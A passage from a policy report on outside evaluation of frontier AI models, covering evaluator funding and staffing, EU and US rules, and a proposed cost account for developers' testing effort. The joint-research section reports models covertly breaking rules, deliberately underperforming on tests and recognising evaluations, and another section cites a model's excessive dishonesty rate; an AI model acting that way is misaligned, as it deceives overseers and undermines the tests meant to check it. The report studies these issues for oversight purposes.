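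AI does not yet readily supply this judgement. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR's staff may be demanding, but the result is striking because the same generation of models can finish software projects that would take a person weeks. A small evaluator can hand much of its engineering to AI agents, but it still needs experienced people to decide what to test.

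### The size of outside evaluators

The table gives the available figures for the main external evaluators.

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year (about $88 million), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Less than a third of UK AISI's | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| METR | No reliable total | About $71 million in commitments raised in six months |
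| Apollo Research | At least the six people it is sending to OpenAI | Unknown |
| SecureBio | No reliable total | Unknown |

UK AISI is the best resourced. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, although this does not help it run closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute, equal to almost two years of its current budget.

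Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that of CAISI, its American counterpart, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them and leave nothing for computing power. It thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which is close to what Britain already spends. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, which would cover little more than IFP's minimal version of the centre.

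CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff and using their expertise. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but its director resigned in 2026 after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. Transformer also reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June, although its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 appeared in July. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move could give their advice more weight with the president, but it would be a serious loss for an office of perhaps thirty people.

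METR has grown fastest. In October 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for around $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than four times that request. This money is in commitments that may cover several years, so it cannot be treated as an annual budget. At IFP's rate it would pay for about 200 person-years of technical work, or fewer if METR has to compete with company salaries. A month after the announcement, Gyges still said METR had too few staff to check Anthropic. He may have been right at the time, since finding and training evaluators takes longer than raising money.

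METR's donors include UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. Public money therefore funds some of the capacity that looks private, and governments get some of their expertise from METR.

Z.ai, which reports "10+" technical safety staff, is the only developer to have given a headcount to compare with these, but spending plans give a rough idea of what the richest companies could do. Anthropic and Accenture have promised $2 billion for embedded evaluation. If spread evenly over five years, that would be $400 million a year, more than four times UK AISI's current budget. It would fund the evaluation of one company's models and any other work the partnership takes on.

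### The price of a hard test

Hard tests are becoming more expensive to build. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) gives an example from EquiStamp, a company that builds and runs evaluations. A client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

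Buying 40 of these flaws for a test would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran it, or between a fifth and two-fifths of CAISSI's annual allocation. The test would also lose its value quickly, because a responsible evaluator would want to report the flaws to the software's makers, and once the makers fixed them, the test would no longer measure what it was built for.

One frontier developer dismissed Canal's concern, telling him that its model could find new flaws by itself using the open internet. If so, that developer need only pay for computing power to get the kind of flaws an outsider has to buy from exploit brokers. But this does not solve the evaluator's problem, because a test built from flaws a model has already found reveals little about the flaws it cannot find, and attacking other people's live software is not an acceptable way to evaluate a model.

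### Tests that outsiders build and developers run

A finished test is the easiest way to transfer expertise, because people can use it without having the knowledge needed to build it. METR built RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks that Google DeepMind's staff run on Gemini models. Much of its value lies in the human results, which METR collected from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Google DeepMind can compare every new model with those results without recruiting its own experts.

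A developer can use an outside group's test without gaining the expertise to interpret the results. SpaceXAI did not need virologists to find that Grok 4.6 scored about three times as high as the average expert on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. But the company also had to judge whether the model was below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge, and it could not determine that from the test's questions and answer key.

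Tests borrowed from outside groups also become less informative over time. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. SecureBio keeps some of its questions unpublished to guard against this, but a developer that runs a test in-house has to see the questions.

Software and policies have spread in the same way. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and METR has released Hawk, a platform for running them on a large scale, which at least one government unit uses. METR also says it prototyped the idea of tying a developer's planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted safety frameworks built on it. Developers share knowledge with outside evaluators too, as when OpenAI advises them on elicitation, but this is mostly advice on how to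 use a finished model.

### Joint research

By doing research together, organisations can share knowledge that a test cannot convey. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether training could make a model less likely to act covertly, such as by secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of written principles against such behaviour before acting. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. In o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

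Neither side could easily have done this alone. Apollo could not train o3, and OpenAI gained tests from people who had spent years thinking about how a model might hide its aims. Together they also found that the models often recognised the tests, which may explain part of the improvement and makes the result hard to interpret. Apollo learned from this experiment what to ask of all developers, and later used the same line of work to argue for deeper access to other models.

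An evaluator who helps design a treatment is less well placed to judge it afterwards. A developer might also train future models on situations like those in the tests, and low scores would then mean less. Apollo and OpenAI reduced this risk by testing on situations far from the training examples, but an evaluator would need to keep some tests secret from the developer to be confident in the results.

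### People who change employers

People carry all four kinds of expertise at once, and many of the best-known evaluators have worked for developers. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became UK AISI's chief technology officer, and the government made her the institute's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also came from industry. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, later became head of AI safety at CAISI, and has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

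Others have moved from evaluators to developers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning, lists Tomek Korbak at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Balesni also co-wrote the study on covert actions. Both then went to OpenAI, where Korbak became METR's technical contact, a job in which his experience at an outside evaluator must have been useful. OpenAI dismissed both men in 2026, and so lost two employees who knew evaluation work from both inside and outside a developer.

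Higher pay draws people to the companies. UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost the same as the standard ceiling for US civil servants that IFP uses in its estimates. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Shares add to the financial cost of moving. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. METR and Apollo are not bound by civil service pay scales, which may be one reason third-party evaluators can compete for people when CAISI cannot.

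Politics can also block a move. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, headed CAISI for four days in April 2026 before the White House removed him. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had gained the experience that qualified him for the job. Any government that distrusts a leading developer will find it hard to recruit the people who understand that developer's models.

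Some of a former employee's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Someone who left a developer two years ago still knows how such a company makes decisions and where awkward evidence is likely to be, but knows little about how it trains its current models and may not be free to discuss what they do know. Hiring from developers is therefore a good way to acquire judgement and skill in elicitation, but it does little to keep an organisation up to date on training methods.

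### Developers that never learn to judge results

A developer that buys its tests from outsiders may never learn to interpret the results itself. This is a real risk where the developer also buys help with interpretation, as Meta did for biosecurity results on Muse Spark, or has few staff who could do it, as may be the case at xAI.

Most of the evidence suggests that using outside evaluators has not stopped the larger developers from keeping expertise in-house. Google DeepMind routinely rated outsiders' findings itself, which weakened independence but gave its staff good practice. When SecureBio reported a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI was able to correct it before launch, whereas a company without capable staff might not have known how. A developer needs people who can challenge an outside result and change the model in response, and contracts with outsiders do not prevent it from keeping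 them.

### Outsiders that fall behind

The opposite worry, that outsiders will lose touch because the best models and methods stay inside companies, is more serious. IFP describes a large knowledge gap between industry and government. Companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret because of competition, and what they tell policymakers tends to be general and sanitised. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, and that they often share one rate-limited connection with other testers and reach its limits before they can run anything large. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because access is voluntary, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies.

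But outsiders have not fallen behind everywhere. UK AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Transformer notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI, which has much less money. This may partly reflect what CAISI is allowed to publish, but it is also what one would expect if budgets mattered. Attackers also have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while the developer has to close them all, so a small, skilled team with enough attempts can keep finding flaws that a much larger team missed.

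Outside evaluators have the least expertise where the evidence stays inside the company, chiefly on how training shapes a model's behaviour and how far AI has automated research. More money would not help much, because METR could spend its $71 million on excellent researchers and still learn only what a developer chose to show it about a training run. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, outsiders most need the knowledge that is hardest for them to get, and they can get it only by working with developers while training is under way.

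## What laws and agreements require of outside evaluation

Few rules require developers to let outsiders test their models. The European Union comes closest to requiring it, through a code of practice that most leading Western developers have signed. American states mainly require companies to publish their safety practices, although Illinois will also require them to hire an auditor. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements.

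A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what the law or its own safety framework requires, mostly by reading records and questioning staff, while a tester finds out what the model can do or how it behaves. A company with an undemanding framework could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. An auditor would be well placed to catch a case like Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate exceeded xAI's own limit, but would not necessarily ask whether the limit was sensible.

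| Rule | What outsiders do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Test the model, with two exceptions | Voluntary to sign, but the law behind it carries fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit compliance every year | Binding, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Nothing compulsory; developers disclose how they use outsiders | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Binding from January 2027 |
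| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies examine models before release | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Assess whether a company's controls work | Voluntary |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

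Appendix 3.5 of the code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model "in addition to internal model evaluations". The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models. They may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer may not control their conclusions. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test data without permission.

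A developer can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk, and it must have no known differences in design or safeguards that make it materially riskier. Because the developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, it will usually choose one of its own.

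This exception suits a cheaper or slightly revised version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, because new flagships score higher than their predecessors. But a model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when assessing risk. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so even a serious search could fail, especially for nuclear weapons. A developer would find it harder to justify using this exception for biology, hacking or scheming,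 where SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research already work with several companies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original signatories. Although Mistral signed, it reported no outside tests for Mistral Large 3. It may have relied on an exception or given the European Commission information that it did not publish.

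The Commission's power to fine these companies began on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know how strictly it will interpret the appendix. Testing time would be an obvious thing to examine first, since Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far fewer than the code's 20 business days. OpenAI released that model a month after the fines became possible. OpenAI could reply that the code's figure is only an example, or that other evaluators had longer.

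Enforcement also depends on staff. When the code was published, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit of its AI Office to 100 people. They had assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Unless the Commission narrows the scope, its evaluators could spend much of their time on models far behind the frontier.

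### State laws in Illinois, California and New York

Illinois has the strictest American rule. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that SB 315 became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Developers must also publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

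Charnock and colleagues quote the statute as requiring an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", so the auditor does not have to test any models. If a developer's framework commits it to outside testing only "as appropriate", the auditor may have little basis for objecting when the developer decides against it. The audit should still make it harder for a developer to ignore its more specific commitments.

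California's SB 53 does not require audits. An earlier draft would have required them annually from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed in 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe their approach to using third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer may lawfully report that none were involved. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as claiming outside testing that did not happen.

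New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues leave both out of their table of American measures on independent verification.

### CAISI's agreements and the June 2026 order

CAISI tests models under agreements that no law requires companies to sign. The first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024 and provide for access to models before and after release.

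President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies access to the models most capable of hacking, up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) emphasises that the framework is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

Developers still have reason to accept the invitation. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. This pressure may be stronger than anything in the state laws, but it favours testing by the US government and does nothing to help METR or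 Apollo Research gain access to companies. In September, UK AISI temporarily lost its early access to new models because of this pressure.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers private evaluators. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved. The accord mentions possible future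 laws but creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December and receiving the first report years later.

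Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. Its phrase "auditor or evaluator" would cover both an accounting firm that reviews documents and a laboratory that tests the company's monitoring by attacking it.

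The order of the deadlines adds to the problem, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. They may be tempted to ask the auditors to help write those standards. Desai warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought evaluators inside, so the accord adds little for them beyond the dates. The accord could matter more at SpaceXAI, which has not named the outsiders who tested Grok's hacking ability.

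### Proposals for licensed verifiers

Several American lawmakers want to license evaluators to make sure they are qualified. Under their proposals, a public authority would approve expert bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems meet set criteria for safety and trustworthiness.

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, the first American framework for classifying and regulating outside AI evaluators. A state agency can designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law does not require any developer to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, and an Ohio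 bill would create voluntary licences.

Two federal proposals would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI license verifiers, despite its small budget. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect verifiers from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because few organisations would assess a frontier model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad would also cover careless verifiers.

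Kalkar and colleagues support licensed verifiers but object to the current designs. They argue that lawmakers concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect more common harms from AI used by employers, hospitals or governments. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use might need an independent check. This is a good argument for adding other kinds of verifier, but a weaker one against assessing frontier developers, since an employer cannot test whether the model it uses would help somebody make a virus.

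The worry about capture applies to any design. A licence would not loosen evaluators' personal ties to developers, and it might let a few approved firms shut out newcomers. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the people who pay from the people who evaluate, through a fund with its own administrator. An independent authority would settle disputes about access, and verifiers could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer could benefit from withholding documents.

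Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even assessments every six months could miss a whole model, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and conditions the verifier examined. This is scientifically sound, but many certificates would soon be out of date. Six-monthly visits to frontier developers would work better as checks on their procedures, alongside separate tests of each major model.

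### Whether developers must keep their own evaluators

No American law described here explicitly requires a developer to employ an evaluation team. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks but lets them decide who does the work. Its law also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report certain dangers, but it does not require a company to have such employees.

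The EU code goes further by treating outside tests as an addition to internal ones. It requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and suggests qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field. Teams must also have adequate staff, computing power and engineering support. The code sets no minimum headcount and does not expressly forbid a company from filling its team with contractors, but a signatory would be unlikely to comply if it left all the testing to independent evaluators.

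The White House accord contains the most explicit commitment to an in-house team, but that team's job is to check that controls work and that someone fixes the problems. A company could meet this commitment with a few compliance staff who never test a model, and it would face no legal penalty under the accord if it had no team.

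## How to count outside evaluation when comparing developers' safety effort

No law or agreement sets how much a developer must spend on evaluation, so people who compare companies have to decide what counts as effort. One system card may include tests that the developer's staff ran, tests that the developer paid outsiders to run, and tests that taxpayers or donors funded. Existing comparisons either grade all these tests together or grade companies' promises, and none measures how much the developer and outsiders each spent.

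### How existing comparisons count outside testing

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its Summer 2026 index. One of the index's six domains, risk assessment, has three indicators for in-house testing (dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, and uplift trials) and three for outside scrutiny (independent review of the company's evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties). Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for the whole domain. The institute sets no fixed weights, so one reviewer can base the grade mostly on in-house testing and another mostly on outside scrutiny. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

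Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. The institute put OpenAI in the lead, partly because OpenAI worked with a variety of outside testers and its own tests covered more risks. One reviewer praised Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research and scheming, but the panel noted the company's "minimal external footprint". The same grade therefore covers different mixes of in-house and outside testing, and readers cannot tell how much outside testing raised OpenAI's grade or how much the lack of it lowered Anthropic's.

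The grading scale adds to the difficulty because it assumes that in-house and outside testing improve together. An A requires state-of-the-art evaluations and strong independent review, a B allows "limited external review", a C "little external input", and a D none. A company with excellent in-house tests and no outside review fits none of these descriptions. OpenAI is also hard to place, since seven outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 or its safeguards, but its grade was closest to a C.

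The index also mainly covers each company's flagship model. It records no independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine companies, including Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. METR had by then reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, but a review of the company's wider reasoning has no obvious place in an entry about one model.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to a B in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), then fell back to a C+. OpenAI's went from a C to a B to a C+. Readers can't tell from the grade alone whether a company tested its newest model less thoroughly, gave outsiders less access, or was graded by reviewers who had become more demanding as models became more dangerous.

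SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, uses fixed weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is whether third parties will replicate the company's capability evaluations. Anthropic scored highest on it with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, and both companies kept discretion over whether to involve outsiders. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

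These scores measure commitments, which can differ greatly from practice. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for external audit because it promised one every year. Meta scored 10%, but later used eight outside partners for Muse Spark. SaferAI's replication criterion is also narrow. If replication means repeating the developer's own tests, as the Frontier Model Forum uses the term, Apollo Research's scheming tests would earn a developer no credit under this criterion.

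The advantage of fixed weights is that readers can see and dispute them. In a July 2025 version of SaferAI's criteria, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), third parties account for 30% of the score for open-ended red teaming. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) shows that internal and external audit count equally. One company scored 75% for external audit and zero for internal audit, so it received 38% for audit overall. A reader who thinks a company without internal auditors should score lower can change the weights and recalculate.

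Zach Stein-Perlman, who complained in 2024 that developers hardly used external evaluators, built a scorecard called AI Lab Watch. He listed actions that companies could take, grouped them into categories, and weighted both by how important he thought they currently were. This weighting suits a reader who wants to know which company is reducing risk the most, but it is less suitable for measuring effort, because an important action, such as letting UK AISI test a model, may take the company very little work. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the past year's models.

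### What companies said about their evaluators' ties

The Future of Life Institute improved its method in 2026 by asking about each outside evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency. These questions were needed because *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the index's previous edition, lists Microsoft's AI Red Team among GPT-5's outside testers, even though Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI. The institute can now record all outside work and judge its independence separately.

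OpenAI gave the most detailed answer. It said it had no governance ties to CAISI, UK AISI, METR, Irregular, Apollo Research or SecureBio. It listed only the first three as having no financial ties and no material commercial dependency. This suggests that OpenAI pays Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio, though it did not say so directly or give any amounts. It also said it does not consider evaluators' free use of its models a financial incentive.

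Google DeepMind replied that it pays its outside testers, that the payment does not depend on their conclusions, and that it checks their independence. It did not answer for each tester separately. Anthropic and Meta left the question blank. Z.ai had nothing to report because it had commissioned no outside tests.

The survey first asked whether a company had commissioned tests from organisations with no financial or governance ties to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said yes, so they either do not count paying for tests as a financial tie or misread the question. The wording needs fixing so that answers do not depend on how each company defines independence.

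The Future of Life Institute then named OpenAI and Google DeepMind when it warned that payment limits evaluators' independence, but it criticised "other companies" for disclosing too little without naming them. This gives a company some reason to leave the question blank next time. An index could remove that reason by scoring a blank as the least favourable plausible answer.

### A cost account

A cost account answers a narrower question than these indices do. It shows how much work went into evaluating a developer's models and who paid for it. It needs four amounts, all for the same year:

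- **H** is the cost of in-house evaluation, including staff, computing power and any questions the company buys for tests that its own staff run and interpret.
- **P** is what the developer pays outsiders to carry out evaluations and reach their own conclusions.
- **S** is what the developer spends on supporting outsiders, such as engineers' time, free model use and the preparation of a helpful-only version.
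- **X** is what outsiders spend beyond what the developer pays them, using money from taxpayers, donors or their own investors.

Three results follow:

- own effort = H + P + S
- total scrutiny = H + P + S + X
- outside share = (P + X) / (H + P + S + X)

The table applies them to two invented developers, with costs in millions of dollars.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| In-house evaluation (H) | 20 | 6 |
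| Payments to outsiders (P) | 1 | 5 |
| Support for outsiders (S) | 1 | 2 |
| Costs that outsiders bear (X) | 3 | 12 |
| Own effort | 22 | 13 |
| Total scrutiny | 25 | 25 |
| Outside share | 16% | 68% |

The total testing in the two companies' system cards is equal, but A did more than three times as much in-house work as B. Own effort is a fairer measure of what each company gave up, because a dollar paid to an outside virologist costs it as much as a dollar paid to an employee. By that measure, A did about 70% more than B.

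The outside share shows who did the work, not who paid for it. Outsiders carry out 68% of B's evaluations, measured by spending, but fund only 48% themselves because B pays them $5 million.

Company size also affects the comparison. Suppose A spends $2 billion a year on developing models and B spends $200 million. A's own effort is then 1.1% of its development budget, and B's is 6.5%. The percentage is a better guide to a company's priorities, but the dollar amount is a better guide to how thoroughly it can test, since a good virology test costs about the same to build whatever the company's size.

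X includes only the part of Accenture's planned $1 billion for embedded evaluation that Accenture does not recover through Anthropic's fees. Otherwise, if those fees cover some of the spending, adding the two companies' investments would count some of the same work twice.

### Hard cases

#### An evaluator that refuses payment

Suppose the evaluators that B pays decide to take no money from developers, as METR has, and find donors instead. P falls from 5 to zero and X rises from 12 to 17. Total scrutiny is still 25 and the outside share is still 68%, but B's own effort drops from 13 to 8. B appears to be doing over a third less because its evaluators have become more independent.

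The account should not credit B with a fee it never paid, because B still has the $5 million. But a ranking based on own effort alone would give companies a reason to prefer evaluators who accept their money. A pooled fund managed by somebody else would solve this, because B could pay $5 million into it without choosing who receives the money. The payment would count towards B's own effort, keeping it at 13, but the resulting work would count as scrutiny only of the companies whose models the evaluators tested.

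Free model use belongs in S, valued at the developer's cost of running the model rather than the price it charges customers. The account can therefore include OpenAI's credits without settling whether they are a financial incentive.

#### One test that covers many developers

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own and covers 56 models from many developers.

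If a test like this cost $10 million to build and the account added the full amount to X for both A and B, each company's total scrutiny would rise to 35. A's outside share would rise from 16% to 40% although A had done nothing, and the account would count the same $10 million twice. Dividing the cost among the developers would avoid the double counting, but A's total would then fall whenever the testers added another company, even if they tested A's models as thoroughly as before.

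The account should therefore list shared tests separately and add to a developer's X only the cost of running them on that developer's models. The same rule applies to tests that outsiders build and developers run. When Google DeepMind runs METR's RE-Bench, its staff time counts towards H, but METR's cost of building the test does not count as scrutiny of Google DeepMind. A developer that helps build a shared resource deserves credit for the expense. For example, Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index.

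#### Tests that nobody invited

Suppose developer C does no testing and offers no access, and a government institute spends $6 million testing its model after release. C's own effort is zero, total scrutiny of its model is $6 million, and the outside share is 100%. If a high outside share earned credit, C would rank above both A and B. The outside share should therefore be used only to describe how the work was divided.

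DeepSeek looks much like C, judging by what it has published. The public has learned a lot about DeepSeek's models from CAISI's tests, but those tests are not evidence of effort by DeepSeek. Publishing the weights made the tests easier, but it also made the models easier to misuse, so it should not count as support for evaluators. The account should also separate work done before release from work done afterwards, since only the earlier work could have influenced the decision to release.

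#### Findings that a developer ignores

A test takes the same resources whether or not the developer fixes the problem it reveals. No combination of H, P, S and X shows whether the developer fixed the problem, so the account needs a separate record of what happened to each serious finding.

The percentage of recommendations a developer acted on would be a poor record of its response. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations it counted, but on 75% of the urgent ones and only 20% of the rest. The overall figure hides this sensible prioritization. A percentage also doesn't distinguish recommendations the developer rejected with reasons from those it left unanswered. Since METR and OpenAI disagreed about how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI had adopted, the evaluator should keep a record as well as the developer.

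In-house findings belong in this record too. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a stronger response than most of the changes outside evaluators have obtained, and a record limited to outside work would omit it.

### Reporting effort, scrutiny and response separately

These cases are a good reason to publish three separate results for each developer instead of one combined score. Suppose evaluators found ten serious problems in A's models and ten in B's. A spent $9 million more on evaluation and fixed two of its problems, while B fixed nine. A combined score would have to weigh dollars spent against problems fixed, and nobody has a convincing way to do that.

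The table gives rules for crediting the most common cases.

| Case | Own effort | Scrutiny received | Response to findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff run a test that an outsider wrote | Staff time and the price of the test | In-house | Record any change to the model or its release |
| An outsider tests the model for a fee | The fee and the cost of support | Outside, with the fee disclosed | Record the developer's reply to each serious finding |
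| An outsider tests the model and declines a fee | The cost of support only | Outside, with no fee | The same |
| A public test covers many developers | Only what the developer contributed | Listed separately as shared | Record any fix |
| An outsider tests the model uninvited after release | None | Outside, after release | Record any fix, or the lack of a reply |

Cost alone does not show how closely outsiders examined a developer. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra and its four months inside OpenAI would differ in kind even if they cost the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, which could express this difference in depth. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that audit reports cover the auditors' expertise, how they were selected, and their conflicts of interest. An index could put both kinds of information next to the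 cost and let readers judge whether a cheap but independent review was worth more than an expensive one by a firm that depends on the developer.

The most useful thing to record about a developer's response is whether the evaluator who found the problem has checked the fix. Marking unverified repairs, such as OpenAI's patches to its monitoring systems, as "reported fixed" would be more accurate than marking them "fixed" or "open".

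### Objections

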